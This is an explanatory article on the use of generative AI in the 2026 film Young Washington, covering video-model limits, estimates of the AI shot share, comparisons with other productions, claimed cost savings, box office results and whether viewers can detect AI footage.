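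Automatic measurements of flicker need careful interpretation. When Jiang and colleagues compared four models on turning a still image into a video, all scored between 95.67% and 98.41% for steadiness. Viewers saw much larger differences, with average ratings for consistency over time ranging from 1.60 to 4.00. The model with the best automatic score for flicker also had the lowest score for movement, and a shot of a nearly motionless river would score very well on such a test.

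Detail drifts when a shot is longer than the model can make in one go. Each new chunk relies on frames from the last one, so a small error in the shape of the bank can grow from chunk to chunk. Longer clips have helped. Cosmos made less than six seconds at a time in 2025, while each prompt for *Hell Grind* produced about 15 seconds, longer than most shots in an ordinary film. Consistency between shots is harder, since the model may generate a new bank for every camera angle. Erwin told Runway that the hard part of one *House of David* sequence was "how do you make all of these shots match".

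Generated video has low resolution mostly because computing power is limited. Even after compression and a further grouping step, the network has to relate more than 84,000 pieces of one Cosmos clip to one another. Doubling both the width and the height would give four times as many pieces and sixteen times as many pairs. Developers keep raising the limit, and *DreamX-Creator* (2026) generates video and sound together at 2K, but a 4K cinema picture is still much larger.

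Generated video has poor colour depth because, according to *Generating HDR Video from SDR Video* (2026), video models train almost entirely on compressed footage with 8-bit colour, which allows 256 levels each of red, green and blue. Cinema cameras commonly record 12 bits or more, or at least 4,096 levels. In a generated shot of an icy river, the brightest snow may therefore be a flat white patch, with no detail for a colour artist to bring out by darkening it. The paper's method has a model produce darker and brighter versions of a clip and then merges them. *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* (2026) instead squeezes a wide range of brightness into a form that the existing encoder can handle. This method needed only 300 pairs of clips to adapt a model, so poor colour depth may be easier to fix than most faults.

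Small changes are still awkward because a second run from different noise can produce a different river. *Omni-Effects* (2025) found that standard models could omit an effect, confuse it with another, or put it in the wrong place, and it uses masks to specify where each effect belongs. A mask also helps with the river, but its edge can be imprecise because each position in the compressed code covers a block of pixels. An artist working in 3D could move one piece of ice a few feet by dragging it and running the simulation again. With a generated river, the artist would probably mask the old and new positions, generate more candidates, and look for one in which the ripples still join up.

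## How much AI is 100 shots, and was the film one of the first?

A hundred shots probably make up about 7% of *Young Washington*. Nobody has published a count of all the shots in the film, so this is an estimate from its running time and a likely average shot length:

$$\text{share of shots} = \frac{N \times a}{T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of AI-augmented shots, $a$ is the average length of a shot in seconds, and $T$ is the running time in seconds. If a 120-minute film (7,200 seconds) has shots that average five seconds, it has 1,440 shots, and 100 shots are 6.9% of the total.

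Five seconds a shot is a reasonable guess, since recent Hollywood features mostly average between three and six. Editors usually cut battles fast, but *Young Washington* also has plenty of conversation in governors' offices and planters' houses, which tends to have longer shots. The running time is slightly uncertain too. The usual figure is 120 minutes, but The Numbers' *Young Washington (2026)*, a listing from before the release, gives 111. The shorter time may suit the estimate better, because a running time includes several minutes of end credits.

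| Average shot | Shots in 120 minutes | AI share | Shots in 111 minutes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1,800 | 5.6% | 1,665 | 6.0% |
| 5 seconds | 1,440 | 6.9% | 1,332 | 7.5% |
| 8 seconds | 900 | 11.1% | about 833 | 12.0% |

AI shots therefore make up between about one in 18 and one in eight of the film's shots. An error in Erwin's count would change this estimate less than an error in the average shot length. At five seconds a shot over 120 minutes, 90 AI shots would be 6.3% of the film's shots and 110 would be 7.6%.

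### Screen time and the size of the change

The AI shots' share of screen time matches their share of shots only if they are as long, on average, as the other shots. At five seconds each, 100 shots last 8 minutes 20 seconds. If they are glimpses of cannon fire averaging two seconds, the total is 3 minutes 20 seconds, less than 3% of the film. If they are slow, wide views averaging eight seconds, it is more than 13 minutes.

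The share of each frame that the AI generated is a bigger unknown. A cannon flash might cover 5% of the frame, and a generated river might cover 90%. One way to estimate the total is to multiply the length of each shot by the fraction of the frame that was generated. For 100 five-second shots at 5% of the frame, that equals 25 seconds of wholly generated film. At 90%, it equals seven and a half minutes. The measure is crude, because viewers look much more closely at a small face in the middle of the screen than at the sky around it.

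Danny Boyle described the AI in his film *Ink* in seconds rather than shots. Murphy (2026) reports in *Danny Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'* that Boyle said the film contains "about 30 seconds" of AI images, which he used to animate photographs. That could be six shots of five seconds or fifteen shots of two. The 100 shots in *Young Washington* almost certainly take up far more screen time, but if most of them had only small additions, the two films could contain similar amounts of generated picture.

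### Erwin's earlier work on *House of David*

Erwin had already used generative AI on this scale in *House of David*, his television series about the biblical king. Chattaway, who writes a film newsletter, reports Erwin's figures as 73 AI-generated shots in the first season and more than 350 in the second. TheWrap reports about 70 "images" in the first and 350 to 400 in the second, but it almost certainly means shots, since Erwin uses that word in the same article.

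According to UBC Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, a post on a course blog, the first season had 850 effects shots, so AI played a part in 8.6% of them. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the estimate of 7% for *Young Washington*, which has a different base. The 850 leaves out shots that needed no effects, and those are usually most of the shots in a historical drama. Nobody has given the number of effects shots in the film.

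A fairer comparison requires estimating the number of shots in a season. A seven-hour season, at five seconds a shot, has about 5,040 shots. By that estimate, AI was used in about 1.4% of the first season's shots and between 7% and 8% of the second's. The share in *Young Washington* is close to the second season's and well above the first's.

So Erwin used the same amount of AI in a cinema film as he was already using in television. The two productions almost certainly overlapped, since filming on *Young Washington* began in Ireland in late August 2025 and the second season of *House of David* started streaming on 5 October.

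The second season also used some of the technology that Erwin later promoted as a new method. Vu Technologies (2025), a partner on the season, announced in November that it had combined generative AI with robotic camera equipment and virtual production, in which actors usually perform in front of large screens showing a digital setting. Vu had its own services to advertise, but its statement shows that Erwin's company was combining these techniques at least five months before the company announced a business devoted to them.

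### *Moses* and the hybrid method

That business is Innovative Dreams, which Wonder Project and Luma announced on 16 April 2026. It is a standalone company within Wonder Project's studio division and also sells its services to other studios. In the announcement, Luma calls the company's AI-assisted method Realtime Hybrid Filmmaking and says it combines performance capture, virtual production and visual effects. Performance capture records an actor's movements and expressions as data that can drive a digital figure.

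Actors on the company's stage can see their surroundings, unlike those in the Irish pool. In shots' *How LUMA’s sweet dreams were made from this*, Luma's chief operating officer, Caroline Ingeborn, explains that the film-makers generate a setting and show it on LED screens behind the actors as they perform. The screens also light the actors' faces and clothes, so artists have less to match afterwards.

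Samira Bakhtiar, who runs Amazon Web Services' media business, told the news site Semafor that film-makers can now see the result in real time instead of waiting weeks, and can reshoot immediately if they dislike it. Her company backs Innovative Dreams, so she has an interest in the method's success.

Erwin wrote and directed *The Old Stories: Moses*, the three-part special that first used the method. The Miami Herald reports that the team wrote prompts for 18 variations of the parting of the sea and threw out the ones that didn't work. Kingsley then reacted to a tidal wave on a 360-degree LED screen. For a palace corridor, the crew stacked cardboard boxes as columns and used AI to cover them with carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, so AI supplied hundreds more people. Erwin's team instead copied filmed extras for the crowds in *Young Washington*. AI also made Kingsley look younger,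 a bigger change than any Erwin has described making to an actor's face in *Young Washington*.

Erwin told the Miami Herald that *Moses* "represented a whole new method of filmmaking for me". In Luma's announcement, he said he believed its workflow was the industry's first of its kind at scale to produce "final pixel" images, which are good enough for the finished programme and not just for planning. That claim depends mostly on what "at scale" means, which he didn't define.

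### Was *Young Washington* the first hybrid feature?

*A once-wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI*, an AFP article in the Oman Observer, calls *Young Washington* the first feature produced with Erwin's hybrid approach. If that approach means the real-time method, the claim is hard to reconcile with the dates, because filming began almost eight months before Innovative Dreams was announced. Luma's announcement mentions the film only as "forthcoming", in a list of Kingsley's credits. If the company had made a feature with its new method, the launch would have been the obvious time to advertise it, but Luma named *Moses* instead, as did Ingeborn.

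Companies often start work before they announce themselves, so people from Innovative Dreams may have worked on the film's effects. They had little time to do so after the announcement. The Numbers dates the film's US age rating to 29 April, only 13 days later, and a distributor normally submits a nearly finished version for rating. Effects work after the shoot also could not have let the actors see the river while they were filming in the Irish pool.

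In AFP's own, looser description of the method, actors perform on a regular set without green screens or motion-capture suits, and AI then generates realistic surroundings. The article doesn't mention an LED stage. The river scene fits this description well, and so does the second season of *House of David*, but that was a series. *Young Washington* could therefore be the first feature that Erwin's company made in this general way, which is a much smaller achievement than being the first product of a new production system.

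It is not clear that *Young Washington* was the first feature of this kind from anyone. *Apartment*, a Korean horror film from the studio CJ ENM, came out on 30 April 2026, six weeks before *Young Washington* premiered. *Four days, a green screen, and AI* (Chaban, 2026) describes how the actors performed on an indoor stage for four days while Google's models supplied every corridor, room and window view. The team made still pictures of each setting, guided by sketches and reference images, then animated them with a video model. Because the actors stood in front of green screens, *Apartment* falls outside AFP's definition. But it also puts real performances in generated places, and at 60 minutes it is long enough to count as a feature under the Academy Awards' 40-minute rule.

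### Earlier films and other kinds of AI

Studios were using machine learning on actors' faces well before video models could generate a usable shot of a river. According to Film Stories, the effects company ILM rendered younger versions of Robert De Niro and his co-stars for *The Irishman* (2019), then had a program search hundreds of old films for frames with similar angles and lighting. For *Shang-Chi* (2021), the studio Rising Sun Pictures trained models on 30,000 pictures of faces and used them to put actors' faces on stunt performers in six sequences. *A Complete Unknown* (2024) used the same general technique in three wide shots of a motorcycle.

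Some of this software only finds things in an image. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which Hannan dates to March 2022, it traced the outlines of figures. For *Dune: Part Two* (2024), the effects team had to give the desert people blue eyes, so they trained a model on the hundreds of blue-eye shots from the previous film. The model located the eyes in each frame and marked their parts, and the artists used those marks to tint the eyes. *Dune: Part Two* may well have had more than 100 shots like this, but the model did not generate anything that the audience sees. A count of AI shots would make the film look similar to *Young Washington*, although the work was very different.

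Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024) is harder to classify. The company Metaphysic trained software on pictures and videos of Tom Hanks and Robin Wright when they were younger, then used it to put younger faces over their performances. The software produced new images from learned patterns, which is what generative AI does, although Film Stories calls it machine learning and separates it from generative AI. The film follows its characters across decades, so the altered faces are probably on screen for longer than all 100 AI shots in *Young Washington* combined.

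Sorting these films by what the software made is more useful than sorting them by technique. *Here* was an early and prominent film that made heavy use of AI faces. There are few examples of AI scenery or other AI pictures of places and things before 2026, and they are small. The best known is *Late Night with the Devil* (2024), a horror film styled as a 1970s talk show. Its directors said they "experimented with AI for three still images", which they edited and used briefly between parts of the programme.

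By the time *Young Washington* opened, other film-makers had generated whole features with AI. Patton (2026), in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free*, reports that the 95-minute *Hell Grind* appeared in May at the Cannes film market, where companies show films to buyers. *Dreams of Violets*, about protests in Iran, was at the 2026 Tribeca Festival. The film's producer, Ash Koosha, says in Morningstar's press release *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* that every image is AI-generated.

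*Hell Grind* also shows how misleading a shot count can be. Its makers reported 253 final shots, so by that measure *Young Washington* has about 40% as much AI as a film with no camera footage of its actors. The figure is also odd because 253 shots over 95 minutes would average more than 22 seconds each, while each prompt produced only about 15 seconds of video. The makers may have left out part of the film or used "shot" to mean something else.

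| Film or series | Date | What AI made or changed | Reported amount | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shang-Chi* | 2021 | Faces on stunt performers | Six sequences | Wide |
| *Everything Everywhere All at Once* | 2022 | Outlines of figures | Not stated | Limited, then wide |
| *Late Night with the Devil* | 2024 | Still pictures | Three | Cinemas |
| *Dune: Part Two* | 2024 | Location of eyes, for tinting | Not stated | Wide |
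| *Here* | 2024 | Faces at different ages | Mainly the two leads | Wide |
| *House of David*, season 2 | October 2025 | Battles and surroundings | 350 to 400 shots | Streaming |
| *Apartment* | April 2026 | All surroundings | Nearly every shot | Breadth not stated |
| *Hell Grind* | May 2026 | Everything | 95 minutes | Film market |
| *Dreams of Violets* | June 2026 | Everything | Whole feature | Festival |
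| *Young Washington* | July 2026 | Scenery, soldiers' clothes, cannon fire | About 100 shots | About 2,700 theatres |

### One of the first, but in what sense?

Piwoński suggested that *Young Washington* might be one of the first widely distributed films to use so much AI. Whether he was right depends heavily on the kind of AI, which he didn't specify.

The claim that the film was one of the first is false if "AI" includes any machine learning. *Shang-Chi* used machine learning and reached far more cinemas five years earlier, and *The Irishman* is older still. The claim is also false if "AI" means software that draws new faces, because *Here*, which made central use of AI, had a wide release in 2024.

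*Young Washington* also wasn't among the first films made mostly with AI, since about 93% of its shots had no generative AI in them, by Erwin's count. *Apartment*, *Hell Grind* and *Dreams of Violets* all used far more AI and appeared before it or at about the same time. *Young Washington* did have a much larger cinema release than a festival or film market provides.

"Widely distributed" is harder to define when streaming is included. Vu Technologies says the first season of *House of David* reached more than 44 million viewers. *Young Washington* had earned more than $40 million worldwide when AFP wrote about it, or about three million admissions at $13 a ticket. Many more people had already seen Erwin's AI shots at home, though in a series with a much smaller proportion of them. Netflix also distributes its films worldwide, and its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said in 2026 that about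 300 of its titles had used generative AI, mainly in post-production. He didn't say how many were films or how much AI each contained. If streaming counts, the claim might still be true, but nobody outside the companies could check it.

In a narrower sense, *Young Washington* was probably one of the first: a live-action feature in wide cinema release whose makers openly said that generative AI had produced a substantial amount of its scenery and action. The earlier films in the table that are known to have had a wide release used AI on faces, outlines or eyes. *Late Night with the Devil*, in cinemas two years earlier, used only three AI-generated images. Doug Liman's *Bitcoin* has AI-generated locations, but it had no release date when Film Stories listed it.

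The word "openly" matters because film-makers have good reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Film Stories says that *Sonic the Hedgehog 3* and *Deadpool & Wolverine* both used AI tools, but nobody has explained how. David Stripinis, a visual effects artist, said that "tons of people" were using AI and couldn't admit it publicly. Even a credit may not settle whether a film used AI. Hannan describes the argument over the comedy *Stop! That! Train!*, whose credits reportedly named an AI effects company while its director insisted that no shots were "conceived by AI". An earlier wide release may have had 100 generated backgrounds that its makers never mentioned. Erwin had more reason than most directors to talk about AI because he was building a business around it.

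Reports of AI in other productions also came quickly. In TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, a June 2026 analysis, a reporter who had attended an industry conference on AI was struck by how many of the projects discussed there were already on air or weeks from their premieres. In September, Boyle described the AI in *Ink*. Later that month, AV Club's *The Artist director used AI in new film, says producer* (2026) reported one major AI sequence in Michel Hazanavicius's war fantasy *The Third Hand*. By late November, David Fincher was defending his use of AI in *Cliff Booth*, according to The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026).

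## Did AI make the film cheaper, and did the film make money?

AI may have made *Young Washington* somewhat cheaper, but neither Erwin nor the companies behind the film have published figures to confirm it. Erwin told *Variety* that AI tools made the river scene safer and more affordable and let the production stay in Ireland. He didn't say how much the tools saved or what he was comparing them with.

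Most of the saving over a trip to a real frozen river, which would have meant paying for travel, safety crews and days lost to weather, came from filming in a pool. Older effects could also have made the pool look wider. Staying in Ireland didn't depend on AI either, because artists could have added an American river to Irish footage without it. Ireland gives film productions a tax credit on much of what they spend there, which is a reason to stay whatever the effects method.

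To measure the saving, someone would need to get an effects company's quote for the same 100 shots, at the same quality and from the same plates, and subtract everything the production spent on the AI versions. They would have to leave out any shots that Erwin added only because AI made them affordable, since those may improve the film but don't reduce its budget. Erwin's talk of a "bigger canvas" suggests that he used some of the benefit to put more on the screen for the same money.

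### A rough limit on the saving

The film's reported budget is $20 million. The calculation below roughly estimates how much of that 100 effects shots could use. It assumes prices from $5,000 to $50,000 a shot, because effects companies seldom publish their prices and the work varies enormously. A cannon flash might take an artist a day, and a simulated river several weeks.

The AI shots also cost money. If the seven people credited in AI roles worked for 26 weeks at $2,500 a week each, their wages came to $455,000. The makers of *Hell Grind* ran about 64 generations for each finished shot. At that rate, 100 shots would take 6,400 generations, costing $32,000 at $5 each. Compositing and finishing at $2,000 a shot would add $200,000. The total would be $687,000, or nearly $7,000 a shot. Discarded attempts would be a small part of that, because the computing would cost far less than the wages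 of the people who sort through them.

| Assumed conventional price per shot | Cost of 100 conventional shots | Saving after AI costs | Share of the budget without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0.5 million | −$0.2 million | −1% |
| $20,000 | $2 million | $1.3 million | 6% |
| $50,000 | $5 million | $4.3 million | 18% |

If the shots were mostly simple, AI may have saved nothing. For AI to have halved the film's cost, the shots would have had to cost an average of more than $200,000 each to make without it, which is hard to believe because they include simple effects such as muzzle flashes. A saving of between nothing and a fifth of the budget seems more likely.

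The real figure could fall outside this range. AI may have let the crew build smaller sets or film for fewer days, and those savings would appear elsewhere in the budget. Erwin may also have paid less for the tools than ordinary customers do, since he runs a company with Luma and has Amazon's backing. In that case, another director couldn't count on the same saving.

### *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* and other claims

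The producers of *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, a thriller about the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, claim a much larger saving. Doug Liman directed the film in a grey-walled London studio over 20 days, and AI supplies the settings and lighting afterwards. According to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie*, the producers say the film cost $70 million and would have cost $300 million to make traditionally, which would be a saving of more than three-quarters.

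The producer Ryan Kavanaugh said the larger number, more than $300 million, was his team's estimate of the cost of making the film "practically", without AI. The script has about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas, and Kavanaugh called this "obviously unproducible". By his own account, then, nobody was going to make the $300 million version. That budget would have been extraordinary for a thriller about cryptocurrency. Prof G Media reports that the average budget of each year's ten top-grossing films, adjusted for inflation, peaked at $272 million in 2022.

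A more realistic alternative would have been a script with perhaps 20 locations, filmed partly on sets and finished with conventional effects. The producers haven't published an estimate for that version, which might have cost more or less than $70 million. AI probably saved a great deal compared with filming the existing script in 200 real places, but that doesn't mean the investors would otherwise have spent another $230 million.

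The AI work also needed 55 artists over 30 weeks of post-production, according to TheWrap. If all of them worked the full 30 weeks at the same assumed $2,500 a week, their wages would be about $4.1 million, or 6% of the budget. Kavanaugh and his partners have a reason to pick a flattering comparison, because they have founded a company, Acme AI & FX, around their method and have ten more projects planned.

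*Doug Liman Says AI Helped Slash 'Killing Satoshi' Budget* (Ruimy, 2026) reported that *Killing Satoshi* had no US distributor in April 2026, when its producers were preparing to offer it to buyers at Cannes. It is unclear whether it has found one since. Shooting ended in March, so 30 weeks of post-production would have run until about the end of October. The $70 million figure dates from before most of the AI work, and effects budgets often grow.

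The description of the Denoised podcast episode *We Talked to the Producer Behind Natasha Lyonne's AI Movie* similarly calls Lyonne's science-fiction film *Uncanny Valley* a $70 million film that she is making for $10 million with the help of AI. This claim has the same weakness, because the $70 million is an estimate for a version without AI, which nobody made.

There is little independent evidence on whether AI makes films cheaper. In June 2025, an interviewee told *Fortune* that the industry was counting on AI for efficiency but hadn't "yet generated proofs of concept that would cause everyone to dive in" (Lake, 2025). Netflix has since bought InterPositive, which makes AI tools for film production, for $587 million, according to the Oman Observer, which also reports that Ted Sarandos credits AI with making productions better and more efficient. The purchase is better evidence than Sarandos's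 remark because Netflix risked its own money. But it shows only that Netflix expects to gain from AI, and Sarandos gave no figure for what the company has saved so far.

### What the film took at the box office

*Young Washington* grossed $7.6 million on its first day and $19.4 million over its opening weekend in the United States and Canada. The weekend total was 29% more than the roughly $15 million forecast during the week of release.

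Whether the film did better than expected depends on which forecast is used, because other forecasters had expected more. ComingSoon reported that on 5 June, analysts at Box Office Theory predicted $28 million for the opening weekend and $105 million for the whole domestic run. Shortly before the release, Box Office Theory (2026) forecast an opening of $23 million or more.

Ticket sales then fell 67% in the second weekend, to $6.4 million (Fortune, 2026). Sales for *Minions & Monsters*, which had opened over the same holiday, fell only 45%. By late November *Young Washington* had taken about $47.1 million, less than half of the June prediction and far below the $85 million at the bottom of the predicted range. Nearly all of this came from the United States and Canada, where Angel puts the total at $47 million. Some foreign income may still come, since The Numbers lists a Spanish release for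 20 November.

### What was left after the cinemas' share

A film that takes $47.1 million on a $20 million budget hasn't made $27.1 million, because cinemas keep roughly half of the ticket money. A simple formula for the result of a cinema release is

$$\text{result} = sG - B - M$$

where $G$ is the box office total, $s$ is the share that cinemas pass on to the distributor, $B$ is the production budget and $M$ is the cost of marketing and distribution. With $s$ at one half, the distributor receives about $23.6 million. Subtracting the $20 million budget leaves roughly $3.6 million to pay for all the advertising.

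Angel's accounts help check how much of the ticket sales cinemas kept. *Angel Studios (NYSE: ANGX) cuts net loss to $5.2 million* (Bannon, 2026) reports that the company earned $29.0 million from cinema releases between July and September. *Young Washington* made most of its money in those months, but the figure also includes two other films, *Brink of War* and *Runner*. If all $29.0 million had come from *Young Washington*, Angel would have received about 62% of the film's ticket sales. Angel's true share must be lower, because some of the money came from the other two films. If Angel received half of ticket sales, those two films would have brought in about $5.5 million, which is plausible.

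Angel hasn't published the film's marketing costs, so the amounts in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed marketing and distribution cost | Result from cinemas | Box office needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | −$1.4 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | −$6.4 million | $60 million |
| $20 million | −$16.4 million | $80 million |

A release in 2,700 theatres with months of advertising almost certainly cost more than $3.6 million to market, so the film probably hadn't earned back its costs from ticket sales alone. Even if all $29.0 million had belonged to this film, which is impossible, it would have had only $9 million to cover marketing.

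That doesn't make the film a failure, because films keep earning from home viewing, television and foreign sales after they leave cinemas. The $20 million may also be the cost before any Irish tax credit, in which case the investors had less to recover.

Angel also earns membership fees. According to Bannon, Angel said that *Young Washington* brought in members. In its 2025 results, Angel valued its more than two million members at $360 million a year, or nearly $180 each. Membership grew by about 335,000 in the quarter the film came out. If the film caused a tenth of that growth, and those members stayed for a year, they would pay Angel about $6 million, which could turn a small loss into a profit.

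The membership figures don't show whether this happened. Angel had added even more members, about 390,000, in the previous quarter, before the film opened. The film may still have brought in people who would not otherwise have joined, or kept existing members from leaving. Advertisements for *Young Washington* can also sell memberships, so it is hard to say how much of the advertising cost to count as the film's.

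Angel might profit from the film through new memberships before the people who financed the production get their money back. The terms of Angel's deal with Wonder Project and its partners aren't public.

### Why people bought tickets

The film's box office revenue can't show whether AI helped it, because it had other advantages. It was about the first president, and Angel deliberately released it on the weekend of the country's 250th anniversary. In McCarty's *Angel CEO Hopes Audiences Are ‘Moved by the Experience’ of New Movie*, Neal Harmon, Angel's chief executive, said the anniversary would be "front of mind" for people that weekend.

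Fortune (2026) reported that total ticket sales that weekend were about 24% lower than a year earlier, so the holiday did not help every film. Box Office Theory had warned that celebrations, heat waves and the football World Cup could affect cinema attendance, and 4 July fell on a Saturday, when many Americans were at barbecues and fireworks. The anniversary probably helped *Young Washington* mainly because of the film's subject.

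Opening on a patriotic holiday doesn't guarantee an Angel film a large audience. *Sound of Freedom*, Angel's 2023 thriller about child trafficking, opened on 4 July and took an estimated $18.2 million over the following weekend, according to Fortune (2023). Supporters could buy "pay it forward" tickets for other people to use. But *Sound of Hope* opened on 4 July a year later and took only $3.5 million on its first day and $3.2 million over the rest of the weekend, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sound of Hope earns Angel Studios’s second-best opening day and A+ CinemaScore*.

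Angel had far fewer members when *Sound of Hope* came out, though. Membership more than tripled during 2025 and stood at 2.61 million just before *Young Washington* opened. At $13 a ticket, the film's opening weekend gross equals about 1.5 million tickets. If a quarter of the members had each brought one guest, they would have accounted for 1.3 million of those. Nobody has published how many members actually went, but there were enough of them to make a big difference to the opening.

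Angel took advance orders for months, but the early sales made up only a small part of the opening weekend. Harmon said that Angel had sold 109,000 tickets by about a month before the release. At $13 each, those tickets were worth $1.4 million, or 7% of the opening weekend's gross. Angel presumably sold many more in the last few weeks before the release, as is usual for films.

Erwin also had an audience of his own. 99.5 The Word's *‘Young Washington’ Shocks Hollywood with Top 3 Finish* calls the film's opening the best of his career, ahead of *I Can Only Imagine* at $17.1 million and *Jesus Revolution*, which he co-directed, at $15.8 million. US prices have risen by more than a quarter since *I Can Only Imagine* came out in 2018, so adjusted for inflation that film had the bigger opening, at over $21 million. Erwin could evidently draw a crowd this large before video generators were good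 enough to use in a film.

If AI contributed to ticket sales, it probably did so indirectly, by making a war film possible on a budget that this audience could nearly support. The same sales would have meant a serious loss on a $40 million budget. But AI would have had to save far more than the rough estimate above to make that much difference.

On 5 July, the film's third day in cinemas, Erwin announced a follow-up about the American Revolution, *1776*. Movieguide's *YOUNG WASHINGTON Snags No. 2 July 4th Movie Spot, Director Begins Sequel* quotes him as saying, "If you think WASHINGTON's big, wait for 1776." The announcement is weak evidence that the first film made a profit, because it came before the steep fall in the second weekend and Erwin said only that the writing had begun.

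## Could viewers tell, and did they mind?

Some viewers suspected AI in *Young Washington* three weeks before Erwin discussed it with *Variety*. They were right that the film used AI, but it is much less certain that they picked the right shots. Critics disagreed about the battle scenes, while the opening audience mostly loved the film.

### Errors in the Fort Necessity clips

Alexander Burns, the historian who started the argument, posted stills along with his complaint about the lighting and movement. As Tan reports, one showed a "beardy fudd with a percussion cap", another a soldier whose look "can't decide if it is 1050 or 1750", and another a left-handed musket. ("Fudd", from the cartoon hunter Elmer Fudd, is slang for an old-fashioned gun owner.)

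A percussion cap is a small metal cup of explosive that goes off when a gun's hammer hits it. Inventors developed it in the early nineteenth century, and armies adopted it around 1840. The soldiers at Fort Necessity in 1754 had flintlocks, in which a spring drives a piece of flint against a steel plate and the sparks light loose powder in a small pan. Viewers can see the difference in a clear still, because a flintlock has jaws holding the flint, while a percussion gun has a plain hammer. The beard is odd too, since most European and colonial men shaved in the 1750s, though a man on campaign might have stopped.

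Armies issued muskets with the firing mechanism on the right and drilled everyone, including left-handed men, to shoot from the right shoulder. If a man fired such a gun from the left shoulder, the pan flashed close to his face. Gunmakers built left-handed guns for private customers, but these guns were rare.

A well-equipped soldier in 1050 wore a mail shirt and a conical helmet, while a French regular in the 1750s wore a long wool coat, a waistcoat, breeches and a three-cornered hat. The Canadian militiamen who fought beside the regulars often wore hooded coats and wool caps, which can look medieval to a modern viewer, but a military historian would probably recognise them.

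The mixed clothing is the best evidence of AI among the three, because generative models easily blend styles from different centuries. Costume departments make plenty of mistakes, but a person choosing each garment would probably notice a gap of 700 years.

The percussion cap is weaker evidence. Hobbyists and prop companies own many percussion guns, and a battle scene is likely to attract bearded enthusiasts who bring their own. Burns's joke fits such an extra at least as well as a generated one. The musket is weaker still, because editors sometimes flip a shot to keep an army moving in the same direction across the screen. If that happened here, the swords would also hang on the wrong hip and the coats would button the wrong way. Conventional effects can cause the same errors, for instance when an artist mirrors a digital soldier to make a crowd look less repetitive, or gives him the wrong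 gun from a library of models.

The three errors together are also weaker evidence of AI than they seem, because one careless props and costume team could have made all of them. Burns was also complaining about the French, while the AI soldiers that Erwin has described were British.

### Erwin's reply

Erwin replied that some users were blaming AI for conventional effects, though D'Silva doesn't connect this to any particular shot. His reply is plausible, since he also said he copied real extras to make his crowds, and a copied extra can look as false as a generated one. Brian Orndorf of Blu-ray.com, whose review Tan quotes, couldn't decide, and wrote of "iffy CGI (which looks like AI at times)". CGI, or computer-generated imagery, is the older kind of effect. Some of the shots that critics attributed to AI could have been made with it, and others with conventional effects.

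Burns's stills are specific frames, so the production could easily settle the matter by publishing the plate, or original camera footage, for each one. If the percussion gun is in the plate, the props department made a mistake. If the plate shows a flintlock, or no soldier at all, the working files should show whether a generative model or an artist using 3D software made the change.

Other people objected to AI however it looked. On Instagram, Tan found a commenter who wrote, "A movie credits people as 'ai artists' … no thank you." The viewer who photographed the credits objected both to the use of AI and to how it looked. He told others not to watch the film, and said he had stayed to the end because the AI moments "stuck out".

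### What the critics thought of the images

Kojder (2026) gave the harshest early verdict in *Movie Review – Young Washington*, for the site Flickering Myth, complaining of "unmistakable, hideous generative AI throughout". Joey Magidson was milder in Awards Radar's *‘Young Washington’ is Hardly Worthy of the Father of Our Country*. Magidson thought the battles "otherwise competently done" and Erwin technically skilled, but found the AI noticeable and off-putting. Gottesman, writing for The Next Move, called the battles "soulless" and "AI-infused", and felt the AI made the war itself seem more pointless.

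Other critics liked the same material. Mick LaSalle of the *San Francisco Chronicle* praised the battle scenes, and Rotten Tomatoes called them "rousing" in its summary of reviews. One favourable critic, who didn't mention AI, found the icy river so convincing that it seemed possible to feel the cold water. The same critic admired the wide views of mountains and rivers and credited the cinematographer for them. AI helped to make the river, and it may have made or extended some of those views.

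A less impressed viewer, who saw the film on 4 July, thought the AI was obvious and singled out the river as its most prominent use. That viewer had read the *Variety* interview before writing, so it is hard to tell what they noticed in the cinema from what they learned later. None of these judgements was blind, including those of professional critics. Kojder's review appeared two days after the picture of the credits, and anyone who stays to the end of the film learns that it had AI artists.

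Rotten Tomatoes counts 35 of 59 reviews (59%) as positive, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 10. Metacritic's weighted average is 49 out of 100, from 13 reviews. Neither score separates opinions of the images from opinions of the rest of the film. Awards Radar gave the film two stars, but it also called the plot boring and the lead miscast. Gottesman's main complaint was that the film had no message, so both reviewers would probably have disliked it even without AI.

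### Why the audience's A doesn't settle it

Audiences gave the film an A on CinemaScore, which surveys people at cinemas on opening night and grades films from A+ to F. In a PostTrak survey, 81% said they would definitely recommend it. These strong results suggest that AI didn't ruin the film for the people who went.

But those people had chosen to see an Angel film about George Washington on the weekend of the country's 250th birthday, so they were likely to enjoy it. Bibbiani (2026) says in *‘Young Washington’ Review* that no other major studio is as committed to serving conservative Christian and American values as Angel. Two years earlier, Angel's *Sound of Hope* got a higher grade, A+, from a much smaller audience.

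CinemaScore surveys only people who see the film, so it misses anyone who avoids it because of the AI. One commenter on the Awards Radar review had been keen to see the film after watching the trailer, but lost interest on learning who had produced it and that it used AI. If 20 of 100 interested people refused to go because of the AI and the other 80 loved the film, it would still get an A. It would also get an A if AI had improved the film, or if nobody had noticed the AI. Distinguishing between these cases would require a second version made without AI and two audiences randomly assigned to the versions.

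### Can people recognise AI video?

Recent experiments suggest that people recognise AI video only slightly better than chance. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people who had no professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video production. Half of the clips were real, and the rest were made by generating video from a written description, animating a still picture, or widening real footage by outpainting. Designers made several versions of each AI clip and kept the best. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked before answering "real" or "AI-generated".

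Participants were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 79% of the animated pictures but only 43% of the clips made from text. They recognised outpainting, the closest match to the river scene, 49% of the time. In historical scenes that fell to 32%, so they mistook the extended footage for real about two-thirds of the time. This last figure rests on only two clips, so it is weak evidence that a widened river in a period film is hard to spot.

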